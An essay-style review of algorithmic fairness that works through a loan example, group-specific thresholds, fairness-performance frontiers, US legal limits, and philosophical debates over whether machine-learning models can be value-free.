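Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, give the full argument. They imagine a social planner, an economist's term for a decision-maker who wants what is best for society. The planner can admit only a fraction *C* of the applicants to some programme. Each applicant belongs to a group *g*, which is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for the other, and has other recorded characteristics *w*.

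Let *θ*(*g*, *w*) be the share of such people who would have the good outcome, such as repaying a loan. Let *P*(*g*, *w*) be their share of the population and *t*(*g*, *w*) the probability that the planner admits them. The planner chooses *t* to maximise

$$\sum_{g,w} \psi_g \, \theta(g,w) \, t(g,w) \, P(g,w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{g,w} t(g,w) \, P(g,w) \le C$$

*ψ* is the weight the planner gives to a good outcome in each group. If *ψ*₁ is larger than *ψ*₀, the planner would accept somewhat fewer good outcomes overall to get more in the disadvantaged group. The result follows in four steps.

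1. Admitting anybody uses up one place and adds *ψθ* to the total. The planner should therefore admit people in descending order of *ψθ* until the places run out.
2. Let *c* be the value of *ψθ* at which they run out. The planner admits people for whom *ψθ* > *c*, which is the same as *θ* > *c*/*ψ*. This gives each group its own threshold, and a larger weight means a lower one.
3. Everyone in a group has the same weight, so the weight can't change who ranks above whom within it. Only *θ* can.
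4. The planner doesn't know *θ*. But each *θ* appears in the sum only once, multiplied by numbers that the planner knows or chooses, so its expected value given the data is all the planner needs. That expected value doesn't depend on *ψ*.

The weights therefore affect only the thresholds. It also follows that the planner should never hide a predictive characteristic, including group membership, from the model. Hiding one forces the model to give the same estimate to people whose chances differ. A planner with the finer estimates could still treat those people alike, so having the estimates can't make the outcome worse.

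The proof is hard to fault, but a critic can dispute the formula it starts from. The formula counts good outcomes among the people admitted and nothing else. The result doesn't answer the objection that a state should never take a person's race into account, whatever the consequences. Rambachan and colleagues also take the weights as given, so they derive what a planner with certain values should do without arguing for those values.

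### A weight in the loan example

Suppose the lender gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 1 from each default. Approving someone who repays with probability *p* brings *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* is above 0.5. The lender approves everyone who scores 0.8 and refuses everyone who scores 0.2. (It has no fixed number of loans to make, so its threshold comes from the cost of a default and not from a shortage of places.)

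Now suppose society decides that a repaid loan in group B is worth 4, perhaps because people in B have few other sources of credit. Approving someone in B is worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 0.2. A's threshold stays at 0.5, but B's falls to 0.2, the repayment probability of B's 750 low scorers. The planner is therefore indifferent between approving and rejecting them. If it approves 500 of them by lot, B's approval rate rises to 75%, the same as A's. The lender can expect 100 repayments and 400 defaults from these loans, so the gains and losses cancel out at a weight of 4. A weight of 3 would rule the loans out, and a weight of 5 would justify lending to all 750.

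A lender could learn from repayment records that its estimated score of 0.2 should be 0.3, but not that its weight of 4 should be 3, because the weight is a value judgement. When the two numbers are separate, people who object to the 400 defaults can see whether they object to the score or the weight. This is harder when a single altered score combines the estimate and the value judgement.

### College admissions with and without race

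In *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) illustrate the result with a national survey of Americans who entered eighth grade in 1988. They used the 4,274 white and 469 Black respondents who had attended a four-year college, and predicted college grades from high school records and test results. They trained one model with each student's race and another without it. A third used data altered so that Black and white students had the same average on every high school measure, a cruder technique similar to warping.

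They then simulated a college that ranks Black and white applicants separately and decides how far down each list to go. Admitting more Black students raised the share of the class with a grade point average below 2.75 with every model, but by different amounts. If the college allowed 14% of the class to fall below 2.75, Black students made up 7% of the class with the race-blind model, 11% with the altered data and 19% with the race-aware model.

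The difference arose because test scores and other high school measures predicted college grades differently for Black and white students. A race-blind model has to fit the same relationship between these measures and grades for everyone, and nine in ten students in the data were white. It predicted a high risk of low grades for some Black students whom the race-aware model placed in the lowest-risk tenth. A college that used the race-blind model would turn away strong Black applicants and admit weaker ones in their place.

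The sample included only 469 Black students, all of whom had already got into college, so the exact percentages are less reliable than their order. But the mechanism is general. Suppose again that 150 of B's low scorers in the loan example have a 0.6 probability of repaying. If a better model could identify them, they would pass the ordinary threshold of 0.5, and 90 would repay while 60 defaulted. The lottery found 100 good borrowers but led to 400 defaults. Better prediction would help B's good borrowers nearly as much, even if the lender gave no weight to equality, and such a lender would welcome it too.

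Kleinberg and colleagues call this kind of gain a "disparate benefit". Their largest example is bail in New York City, where they estimate that following an algorithm's predictions could cut the jail population by 42% without increasing missed court dates. Black and Hispanic defendants accounted for nearly 90% of jail stays.

### When the records are biased

Bias in an input is the easier case. Suppose a firm predicts future sales from past sales and managers' ratings, and the managers give every woman the lowest rating. A model that doesn't include sex as an input will treat the ratings as informative for everyone and predict women's sales too low. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if sex is included, a model with enough data will learn that the ratings predict men's sales but not women's.

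This works because the sales figures are sound. But the recorded outcome is often suspect, as when an employer wants to know about productivity and has only performance reviews. Rambachan and colleagues show that the planner should still use the data, unless the planner believes that the recorded outcome carries no information about the real one. With enough data, the planner can predict the recorded outcome as accurately as possible, then use beliefs about how the two outcomes are related to convert this into a prediction of the real outcome.

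If the planner believes that credit records capture only three-quarters of the true repayments in group B because they leave out informal lenders, a recorded score of 0.6 means a true probability of 0.8, and a threshold of 0.5 on the true scale becomes 0.375 on the recorded one. This correction doesn't express a preference for B. If the planner also gives B's repaid loans a weight of 4, the threshold falls to 0.2 on the true scale, or 0.15 on the recorded one. Someone who sees only the 0.15 can't tell how much of it comes from the measurement correction and how much from the planner's values.

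The training data contain only recorded repayments, so the figure of three-quarters can't come from them. It is the planner's own belief, and people who distrust the records will choose a different figure from the people who compiled them. The result therefore moves the argument about biased data from the training of the model to the conversion afterwards, without settling it.

Rambachan and colleagues also describe a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group as an "easy solution" to biased reviews, but it seems to work only if reviewers mark down everyone in the group to the same degree. If they mark down only the women who work part-time, a lower threshold for all women will wrongly favor women who work full-time. The planner's general method can handle this by converting the part-timers' scores separately, but only if the planner knows that their reviews are biased.

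### Accurate predictions and just allocation

In *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, the social scientists Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2022) reach a similar division from theories of distributive justice. They treat fairness as a property of the prediction and justice as a property of the rule that allocates the good. On their preferred definition, a prediction is fair if its errors aren't systematically related to any feature of the people concerned, recorded or not. An allocation rule is just if it comes close to a well-justified principle of justice.

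They discuss four such principles: equality, desert, need and efficiency. In one example, a university department predicts researchers' future h-index, a measure of how often other people cite their work. It can interview the job candidates with the highest predictions, on the basis of desert. It can also offer a career support programme to the employees with the lowest predictions, on the basis of need. Both decisions use the same kind of prediction, and the department cannot work out from the prediction alone which people to favour.

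Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, had already shown that building equality into a prediction can conceal injustice. In their example, an employment agency predicts who will still be out of work in six months and gives those people training. If employers discriminate against women, women will have the higher risk. A model that must predict the same rate of unemployment for both sexes conceals this difference, so women get less training than their real risk would justify. Kuppler and colleagues want the model to show the injustice accurately, so that a "(hopefully) benevolent decision-maker" can correct it.

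Even so, the division is incomplete, because the principle of justice also determines what to predict. Kuppler and colleagues imagine three people and two units of some good, which would improve the first person's outcome by 2, the second's by 3 and the third's by 4. The second and third people would receive the good under a principle of efficiency, but the first and third would receive it under equality of outcomes, because of where each of them started. A prediction of how people will fare without help is not enough to apply either principle. Efficiency requires an estimate of the difference the help would make, which is usually harder to produce. An agency that switches from allocating by need to allocating by efficiency must therefore change its model as well as its decision rule.

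### When changing the estimate gives a different answer

In the loan example, warping raises scores and weighting lowers the threshold, but both can lead to the same 500 extra loans in B.

The two approaches can lead to different decisions when the cost of a default changes. Suppose interest rates shift and each default now costs 3. The ordinary threshold rises to 0.75. The 500 people with a warped score of 0.8 still pass, although the lender can expect only 100 repayments from them and losses of 1,200 from defaults. A planner who weights B's repayments at 4 raises B's threshold to 3/7, or about 0.43, and refuses them. The warped score describes the FiND world, so it doesn't reflect what defaults cost in the actual world, whereas the planner's weight limits how many defaults each repayment in B can justify.

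A group threshold and warping can also pick out different people. The threshold always takes the members of B with the best real prospects, because the weight can't change their order. Warping can reorder them, since it may raise some people's scores and lower others', as it did in the COMPAS data. Someone who thinks the real ranking within B also reflects past injustice may prefer the new order, while someone who wants the places in B to go to those most likely to succeed will prefer the threshold.

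The employment agency is a third case. If the agency helps women because their risk is higher, a prediction for a world where their risk is not higher removes the reason to help them. The agency could avoid this by declaring sex unprotected for this decision, but it would then be using the real prediction again.

### What a frontier can settle

Choosing a weight is difficult without knowing how much fairness or performance would be lost. Researchers therefore calculate the Pareto frontier between the two, which is the set of decision rules where improving one means worsening the other. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) found that for yes-or-no decisions, a wide range of fairness metrics and any way of building the system, the frontier consists of group-specific thresholds applied to each person's probability of success. Its position depends on the population, how much each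 outcome is worth to the people involved and the fairness metric, but not on whether the developer changes the data, the training or the decision rule.

This gives everybody the same benchmark. With only a good estimate of how the probabilities are distributed in each group, an analyst can work out the best that any system could do. A court could use the benchmark to ask whether a company might have met its goal with less inequality. US lawyers call this the search for a less discriminatory alternative.

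In the loan example, the frontier does not determine how the lender should close the gap in approval rates. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 1, approving only the high scorers earns the lender 600 and leaves a gap of 50 percentage points. Lending to one more low scorer in B costs 0.6 on average, as does refusing one high scorer in A, and either change narrows the gap by a tenth of a percentage point. Closing it completely therefore costs 300, whether the lender approves more applicants in B, refuses more in A, or does some of both.

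| Approved in each group | Total loans | Repaid | Defaults | Profit | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 650 | 350 | 300 | 0 |
| 750 | 1,500 | 900 | 600 | 300 | 0 |

All three policies are on the frontier and are equal in profit and fairness. But the first refuses loans to 500 people in A whom the lender would otherwise have approved and does nothing for B, while the last gives loans to 500 more people in B, 400 of whom default.

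The frontier depends on the metric. Suppose the lender wants to equalise the true positive rate, the share of good borrowers it approves. The cheapest way is to turn away about 286 of A's high scorers, which leaves a profit of 429. Raising B to A's level would mean approving about 615 of B's low scorers, and profit would fall to 231. An optimiser set to close the gap at the lowest cost would choose the first option, and nobody in B would gain. Philosophers call this levelling down, a standard objection to strict equality. Wilms and Heitz also cover metrics based on the worst-off group instead of the gap, which the mathematics handles equally well. A lender using one of those would have to approve more people in B.

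Wilms and Heitz found that, for some metrics, the frontier can include *upper* thresholds, under which an institution accepts the members of a group who are less likely to succeed and rejects those who are more likely to. This can happen when someone requires a statistic to match across groups and leaves the optimiser to find the way that loses the least utility. The planner never gets this result, because the planner's weights preserve the order within each group. I see nothing in the mathematics that forbids such a rule, so whoever chose the metric has to decide whether they intended it.

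Even with a single agreed metric, somebody has to choose a point on the frontier. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine two hiring algorithms, one of which selects workers who are 1% more productive but hires 10% fewer people from minorities. An analyst can supply both percentages, but deciding whether the gain in productivity justifies the drop in minority hiring is a value judgment, like deciding whether the weight in the loan example should be 4.

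### A badly chosen target

The planner's result takes the outcome of interest as given. If a health programme wants to reach the sickest patients but predicts their costs, a more accurate model will only identify the expensive patients more reliably, and we can't discover this mistake from theorems about estimators.

Kleinberg and colleagues offer a way to locate the problem. Let *D* stand for the average difference between two groups. The difference in scores then splits into four parts:

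$$D_{\text{score}} = D_{\text{true}} + (D_{\text{recorded}} - D_{\text{true}}) + (D_{\text{inputs}} - D_{\text{recorded}}) + (D_{\text{score}} - D_{\text{inputs}})$$

The gap between the predictions for two groups can be divided into four parts. The first, called structural disadvantage, is the real difference between the groups in the outcome that matters. The other three come from the choice of outcome to predict, the choice of inputs and the training procedure. Suppose 65% of group A and 45% of group B would repay a loan, but the records show 65% and 35%. Of the 30-point gap in the records, 20 points are structural disadvantage and 10 come from choosing recorded repayment as the outcome.

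The equation is true by definition, since the added terms cancel. But an analyst needs the true figure of 45% to use it, and if anyone had that figure, the lender would have used it as the target. In practice, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing the chosen target with the alternatives. For example, a firm may say it predicts punctuality because it values punctuality most, but its past promotions and performance reviews may show otherwise. This comparison can expose a pretext, but it can't show that an honestly chosen target is the right one.

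### A designer with other aims

The planner makes the decisions and shares society's goals. Most lenders and employers have goals of their own, and Rambachan and colleagues consider how a regulator should treat firms when some want to discriminate. The regulator can't tell which firms those are, knows less than firms do about what predicts good work, and can only forbid the use of certain characteristics.

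Without algorithms, the regulator faces a dilemma. If it bans the use of group membership, a discriminating employer will use any characteristic that helps screen out the disadvantaged group, even one that doesn't predict productivity. Banning more characteristics prevents this but makes honest employers' judgements worse. Even the best rules leave some discrimination. They resemble existing US law, which prohibits both disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their group) and unjustified disparate impact (using a neutral-looking criterion that harms one group more).

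With algorithms, the outcome depends on disclosure. If firms must hand over their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can see which characteristics predict productivity. It can then let firms use all of these characteristics and require discriminating firms to choose as non-discriminating firms would, which reduces discrimination to zero in the model. Without disclosure, the regulator bans characteristics, much as it did for human decision-makers.

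The second half of this result seriously qualifies the first. Fairness does not change the estimator when the person who cares about it also controls the decision, but when someone else controls the decision, restricting the inputs can be the best tool available. The model also assumes that group membership predicts nothing once the other characteristics are known, and that the regulator would rank applicants much as an honest firm would. Disclosure can therefore stop a lender from setting a higher threshold for B out of prejudice, but it gives the lender no reason to adopt a weight of 4.

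### Whether group-specific thresholds are legal

In the United States, the planner's solution conflicts with the law at two points, because it uses group membership in both the prediction and the threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote in 2019 that courts "would be very uncomfortable" with the explicit use of race, and that this discomfort might be mistaken in the case of algorithms. At that time, the Supreme Court still let universities consider race to promote diversity. In 2023 it ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so a college could hardly keep separate lists of Black and white applicants today. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Credit law also generally prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently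 because of their race or sex.

A legal ban changes the planner's problem itself. Suppose the law requires the lender to treat everyone with the same characteristics *w* alike, whatever their group, but the planner still gives B's repayments a weight of 4. Let *q* be the share of people with those characteristics who belong to B. If the lender can make only a fixed number of loans, the planner's best ranking is now by

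$$(1-q)\,\theta_A + 4q\,\theta_B$$

where *θ* is the repayment probability in each group. This number is no longer an estimate of anybody's chance of repaying. It rises with the chance that the applicant belongs to B, so the value judgement has moved into the score. The planner could still write down the weight and the estimates separately, but the people who use the score would see only the mixture. A court might object to this ranking as well, since it uses other characteristics as a stand-in for the group.

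The same thing can happen unintentionally. Wilms and Heitz describe a developer who builds fairness into the training of a model that has no access to the protected attribute, and the resulting system applies group-specific thresholds anyway. If the other inputs reveal enough about group membership, a law that forbids open group-specific thresholds may encourage hidden ones. Warping does not solve this problem, because adjusting a new applicant's features requires knowing their group.

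### Predictions that serve a decision

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, accept the distinction between prediction and decision but reject the idea that fairness applies to prediction and justice to decision. Like Bothmann and colleagues, they hold that a model can't be unfair until someone acts on its predictions. Against Kuppler and colleagues, they conclude that fairness is a property of the whole system, and that a prediction's "sole purpose" is to inform the decision-maker.

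They start from the lender's threshold. If a repaid loan earns *α*, a default costs *β* and the lender could earn *γ* by investing the money elsewhere, it should approve an applicant when

$$p > \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\alpha + \beta}$$

With *α* = *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0, this gives 0.5, and raising *α* to 4 for group B gives 0.2. The modeller usually knows none of these numbers, and they may change after the model is finished. A model that returns only "will repay" or "will default" therefore has a built-in threshold that may be wrong for the lender. Scantamburlo and colleagues want the modeller to supply probabilities instead.

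Each side must then give the other certain information. A lender that cares only about profit must tell the modeller what to predict, and needs the model, its measured performance and a way to convert its scores into probabilities. If the lender also wants to meet a fairness condition, it must say which groups matter. The modeller must then supply a separate conversion for each group and the distribution of probabilities within each, because the lender can't calculate group thresholds without them. Methods that build fairness into the data or the training require even closer cooperation. Those that build it into the training also require the lender to fix its decision rule beforehand, which leaves it less free to change the rule later.

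Their account also reveals a limit of the original claim about estimators. Errors far from the threshold do no harm because they don't change any decision. When the lender uses a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the model doesn't need to distinguish a probability of 0.1 from one of 0.3. Once B's threshold is 0.2, that distinction determines who gets a loan. The planner's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the planner uses the data perfectly or has enough of it to make the estimates almost exact everywhere. A real team has limited records and time, and perhaps a model too simple to be accurate at every level of risk. It therefore needs to know the weight to decide where accuracy matters most.

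## The view that no modelling step is free of values

Rambachan, Kuppler, Scantamburlo and their colleagues want modellers to supply accurate estimates and decision-makers to supply the values. This division works only if modellers can produce estimates without making value judgements, which many philosophers of science think is impossible.

People who hold this view argue against the value-free ideal, the view that social and ethical values should play no part in drawing conclusions from evidence. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, traces the ideal to philosophers who wanted to hold science above the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s. They separated how scientists come up with ideas from how they justify them, and held that only the justification had to rest on reason and evidence. Defenders of the ideal accept that values influence which questions scientists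 study and what people do with the answers. They also let scientists prefer theories that are accurate, simple, consistent, broad in scope and fruitful for further research, a list from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Philosophers call these qualities epistemic values because they are meant to help people find the truth.

Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, gives two reasons for wanting such a rule. One is the danger of wishful thinking, since wanting something to be true is no evidence that it is. The other is democratic. People rely on science to decide what to do, and scientists who build their own values into a finding narrow those people's options without their consent. Both reasons also apply to a bank's modeller. A loan officer who takes a score of 0.2 to be an estimate will not check whether the modeller's political values influenced it.

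### The argument from inductive risk

The best-known attack on the ideal comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Critics had already pointed out that scientists choose their topics for reasons of value and have ordinary human prejudices. Rudner thought these points weak, because a defender can reply that choosing a topic comes before the science and that prejudice is a failure to do it properly. The stronger argument is about a scientist who does everything right:

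1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ethical sense.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements as scientists.

Rudner supports the third premise by comparing the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. A manufacturer who is 95% sure of each might ship the buckles but should not sell the drug. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, so the difference must come from the consequences of being wrong. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of harm from accepting a false conclusion or rejecting a true one.

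Dressel writes the required probability as a formula. If *U* is the value of each possible result, someone should accept a hypothesis when its probability is above

$$t = \frac{U(\text{averted error}) - U(\text{error})}{[U(\text{averted error}) - U(\text{error})] + [U(\text{truth}) - U(\text{missed truth})]}$$

If selling a safe drug is worth 1, selling a poisonous one −999, and selling nothing 0, then *t* is 0.999. If selling a bad batch of buckles is worth only −4, *t* is 0.8. The lender's ordinary cut-off of 0.5 comes from the same formula.

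Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, finds this kind of reasoning on both sides of the COMPAS dispute. Those who want equal false positive rates think that wrongly labelling Black defendants as dangerous is so harmful that courts should demand more confidence before doing it. Defenders of the tool reply that judges would probably make more biased decisions without it.

In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to steps that come before any conclusion. She discussed experiments that expose rats to dioxins to find out whether these chemicals cause liver cancer. Pathologists judge whether each tissue sample is cancerous, and some samples are borderline. The pathologists have no say over regulation, but their mistakes affect it. Counting all the borderline samples as cancerous makes dioxins look more dangerous and may lead the government to regulate industry too strictly, while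 counting none of them may lead it to protect the public too little.

### Handing over only a probability

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should not accept hypotheses. They should instead assign each one a probability, given the current evidence, and leave other people to act on it.

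In his example, tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys, but not for a doctor to inoculate children. The hypothesis is the same in both cases and is not about who will receive the vaccine, so there is no single answer to how probable it must be. The difficulty is worse for a scientific law, which people rely on in many decisions with very different stakes.

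This supports the advice of Scantamburlo and colleagues to provide probabilities instead of verdicts. Johnson notes that Northpointe could defend COMPAS in this way. The company's guide for practitioners describes five steps of case management, with COMPAS used only in the first, assessment. Officials then interpret the result, make a plan, carry it out and evaluate it. Jeffrey presented the position only as what follows from the argument without its first premise, and not as fully satisfactory.

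Isaac Levi objected to a different part of the argument in the early 1960s. He agreed that scientists accept hypotheses, which Jeffrey denied, so the two replies are incompatible. But Levi distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding what to do. A researcher who only wants to know the truth about dioxins can still set a demanding standard of proof, because a false discovery would mislead later research. If the evidence falls short, the researcher suspends judgement. The interests of industry and the public become relevant when a regulator decides what to do.

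Levi's distinction would allow a modelling team to conclude that missed payments predict default without taking a view on who should get a loan. The team has a weaker claim to neutrality once it delivers a score, because delivering a score is an action and the team usually knows what the bank will do with it.

### What it takes to produce a probability

Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists need only report probabilities. He argued that reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that assigning a probability does not mean accepting anything. This seems right as a point about states of mind, since someone can be 80% sure of rain without first accepting a hypothesis about how sure they are.

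The counter-reply is stronger as a point about the work modellers do, because they have to estimate their probabilities from data. Suppose that the score of 0.2 for group B's low scorers comes from the records of 750 earlier borrowers like them. Of these, 150 repaid, 525 defaulted, and 75 have records that end before their last payment was due. The estimate is 0.2 if the modeller counts those 75 as defaults and 0.3 if the modeller counts them as repayments. Suppose also that society values a repaid loan in B at 3, which puts B's threshold at 0.25. The modeller has reported only a probability, as Jeffrey advised, but whether any of B's low scorers get a loan depends on how the modeller counted the 75 incomplete records.

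The modeller could report that the probability lies between 0.2 and 0.3. That is honest, and where one or two choices are in doubt it may be all that anyone should ask. A real model depends on many such choices, including which records to exclude, how to fill gaps and what shape of relationship to assume. If the modeller varies all of them, the range may become too wide to use. If the modeller varies only some, somebody has to judge which alternatives are too implausible to matter, and that judgement can be wrong at other people's expense. (How much the choices change who gets what is a question for experiments.)

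The form of the report matters as well. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument fails, but revives its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by considering how they must communicate their results. Because COMPAS reports only whole numbers, two defendants with different estimated risks can look identical to a judge, and two with almost the same risk can look different, depending on where somebody drew the boundaries. Johnson adds that risk scores sway judges' rulings, often with larger sentencing disparities for marginalised groups, so a team cannot count on judges to treat a score as a bare estimate.

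Dressel asks whether even an ideal scientist would have to use social values. To answer this, Dressel splits the *U* in the formula into a result's value for science, weighted by *T*, and its value for everyone else, weighted by 1 − *T*. Suppose that a true finding about the drug is worth 1 to later research and a false one is worth −4. A scientist who sets *T* at 1 and ignores patients will accept the hypothesis at a probability of 0.8. A scientist who gives research and patients equal weight will accept it only at 0.998. Because *T* can be 1, Dressel concludes that inductive risk does not force an ideal scientist to use social values, but that such a scientist should sometimes use them.

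The same verdict seems right for the 75 files. The modeller can settle them by the bank's usual convention without thinking about borrowers, but the convention will still favour one kind of mistake over the other, and nobody will have considered whether that kind is less harmful. Handing over scores is very useful because it keeps the modeller out of choosing the threshold, but it does not make the scores value-free.

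### Johnson's case that algorithms are value-laden in principle

The argument from inductive risk depends on the harm that mistakes can do. Johnson also makes a broader argument that does not depend on biased data or careless engineers. It would apply even to a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests.

The argument for this view starts from underdetermination, meaning that any finite set of data is consistent with many different conclusions. Suppose a lender has repayment records for people who earn between 20,000 and 60,000 a year. A line that keeps rising, a curve that levels off and a curve that plunges at 61,000 could all fit these records equally well. To score someone who earns 80,000, the model needs an assumption that is not in the records. Johnson calls such assumptions "canons of inference". In machine learning they include the type of model and the loss function, the measure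 of error that training is designed to reduce.

Johnson argues that epistemic values cannot be cleanly separated from social ones, using two arguments drawn from the philosopher Helen Longino. Johnson is replying to defenders of the value-free ideal, who will say that engineers should choose their canons by epistemic values alone.

One argument is that the choice to value consistency or novelty in a theory is partly political, even though consistency looks purely technical. Kuhn's list of values includes consistency with what scientists already accept. Some feminist philosophers favour novelty instead, because accepted theories have helped to hide women's oppression. Anyone who prefers consistency in that situation sides with the status quo, knowingly or not.

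The other argument is that epistemic values take on social content from the world in which people apply them. Johnson's example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The clinical trials had not accounted for average differences in how men and women metabolise the drug. Twenty years later, research on sleeping drugs and driving found that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should. Many women who took the drug at night still had enough in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. On Johnson's reading, the researchers were following the epistemic value of simplicity, which favours positing as few kinds of thing as possible. But because their society treated men as the standard case, assuming one kind of patient meant assuming a male patient, and so the preference for simplicity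 favoured men.

### The stages of a recidivism tool

The philosopher Justin Biddle has listed where values enter the development of tools that predict reoffending. The list, which Sterkenburg (December 2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, quotes, has six stages:

1. identifying and framing the problem;
2. decisions about data and about what the model should be able to do;
3. designing for accuracy and explainability;
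4. designing for a particular conception of fairness;
5. choosing the outputs;
6. deciding how transparent or opaque the deployed tool will be.

COMPAS illustrates several of these stages. Counting a new arrest as reoffending belongs to the second stage, the conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates to the fourth, and the scale from 1 to 10 to the fifth. The list is hard to dispute as a description of how people build such tools.

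Biddle's account does less to support Johnson's claim about principle. Sterkenburg points out that "algorithm" can mean either the trained model, which scores defendants, or the learning algorithm, the procedure that turned past records into that model. Biddle's account moves between the two. The framing, the data and the deployment all lie outside the learning step. Johnson sets the first two aside to ask the harder question of whether values must also enter inference itself.

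### Values as causes and values as reasons

Whether every modelling step involves values depends on what it means for a value to enter a choice. Sterkenburg uses a distinction from the philosopher Zina Ward. A value can be a cause of a choice, as when a company's hope of profit leads it to build a model. It can also be a reason for the choice. A motivating reason is one that moved the person, while a justifying reason counts in favour of the choice whatever moved the person. Ward imagines a politician who owns a nursing home and votes for more generous health benefits for the elderly. His motivating reason is the money he stands to make. The justifying reason he gives is that the health system has gaps and inequalities, and this may be a good reason.

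If an algorithm is value-laden whenever values caused someone to build it, then every algorithm is value-laden, because somebody's values led to every project. Sterkenburg agrees with Ward that this makes the claim trivial. The interesting claim is about values as reasons for modelling choices, and the Ambien case seems less decisive for that claim than Johnson suggests. Social values may well have caused the researchers to treat men as the standard patient. But the assumption that one dose suits everyone was false, and a trial that measured the drug in women's blood the next morning could have exposed it. A scientist who cared only about accuracy would have had sufficient reason to object.

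Johnson could reply that the assumption seemed simple only because of the society the researchers worked in. That is plausible, and it is a good reason to distrust a technical team's appeals to simplicity. But it does not follow that accuracy and equality are the same sort of reason.

### Reasons that are only about getting the answer right

Sterkenburg finds Johnson's inference from underdetermination to social values "too quick". Data do not determine a conclusion by themselves, so an engineer must add assumptions, but those assumptions can express beliefs about the subject rather than social values. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues built a neural network to read handwritten digits from US mail. They designed it on the assumption that a feature detector useful in one part of an image would probably be useful in others. The training images did not prove this. They assumed it because of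 what they knew about recognising shapes, not because of any view about whom the postal service should favour.

Other reasons are mathematical. A standard learning rule picks, from a fixed set of candidate models, one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the cases are independent draws from the same population and the set of candidates is limited enough, a theorem guarantees that, with enough data, the rule will very probably find a model almost as accurate as the best one in the set. This gives an engineer a reason based only on accuracy to keep the set small. Underdetermination remains, because other theorems show that every learning algorithm does badly in some possible situations, so the engineer still needs a belief about which situation is the real one.

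Someone could ask what justifies that belief, and then what justifies the justification. David Hume's problem of induction suggests that these questions never reach a final answer. Sterkenburg replies that social values would not provide one either, because if they did, they would have solved Hume's problem. The lack of an ultimate epistemic reason does not show that the reason must be social.

So far this favours the value-free ideal, but Sterkenburg does not defend it. In practice, epistemic reasons do not settle every choice the engineer has to make. LeCun's team could not train its network directly on the number of misread digits, because the training method needs a measure of error that changes smoothly. It used the average squared error instead, which was convenient but not required by the evidence. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with social values such as fairness.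 He also admits that nobody can neatly separate the learning step from the rest of a project, since choosing a measure of error partly defines the problem.

Johnson and Sterkenburg therefore agree that values enter real systems but disagree about whether epistemic reasons have any independent standing. Sterkenburg has the stronger case. If all epistemic reasons were really social ones, a reviewer could not distinguish a modeller who uses squared error because the software requires it from one who counts a default in group B as twice as bad as a default in group A. A reviewer who keeps the distinction can ask for the epistemic reason behind each choice and look hardest at the choices that have none. But Sterkenburg deliberately sets aside the argument from inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest, and his criticism of Johnson does not remove the problem of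 the 75 files.

### Which value influences are legitimate

Rudner concluded that scientists should become precise about the value judgements they make, not that they may believe what they like. His reason was that judgements made "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly" leave part of the method out of control. Stating the judgements precisely still does not show which of them are acceptable.

*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* uses a classification from the philosophy of science to sort the proposed tests. Suppose the modeller counts all 75 incomplete files as repayments, which raises the estimate for B's low scorers to 0.3. The tests apply different criteria to this choice.

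| Test | Question | When the choice passes |
|---|---|---|
| The value itself | Is this a value that may shape the system? | If helping group B is an acceptable aim |
| Consequences | Does the choice lead to good results? | If the model performs well, or more good borrowers get loans |
| Role in reasoning | Did the value set the standard of evidence or replace the evidence? | If the modeller wanted stronger proof before calling anyone a defaulter |
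| Process | Did the choice come about in a proper way? | If it followed a rule that the bank had published in advance |

Calls for fair, feminist or decolonial machine learning mostly judge the use of a value in modelling by whether the value itself is good. This test is direct, but people in a plural society disagree about which values are good and how to rank them. Even a value everyone accepts can be used in the wrong way. For example, a modeller who sincerely cares about equality might mark the files as repaid while believing that most of the people in them defaulted.

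Many engineers apply a narrow test of consequences, which allows any value to influence a model as long as performance does not suffer. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* criticises this test using the example of a tool that scores the sentiment of job applicants' CVs. The tool rates "I am a highly motivated individual" as positive and "I am interested in a software development role" as neutral. It might measure sentiment very accurately and still put applicants from some cultures at a disadvantage. A wider test could count that harm, but whoever applied it would have to weigh the harm against the benefits, which again involves ranking values.

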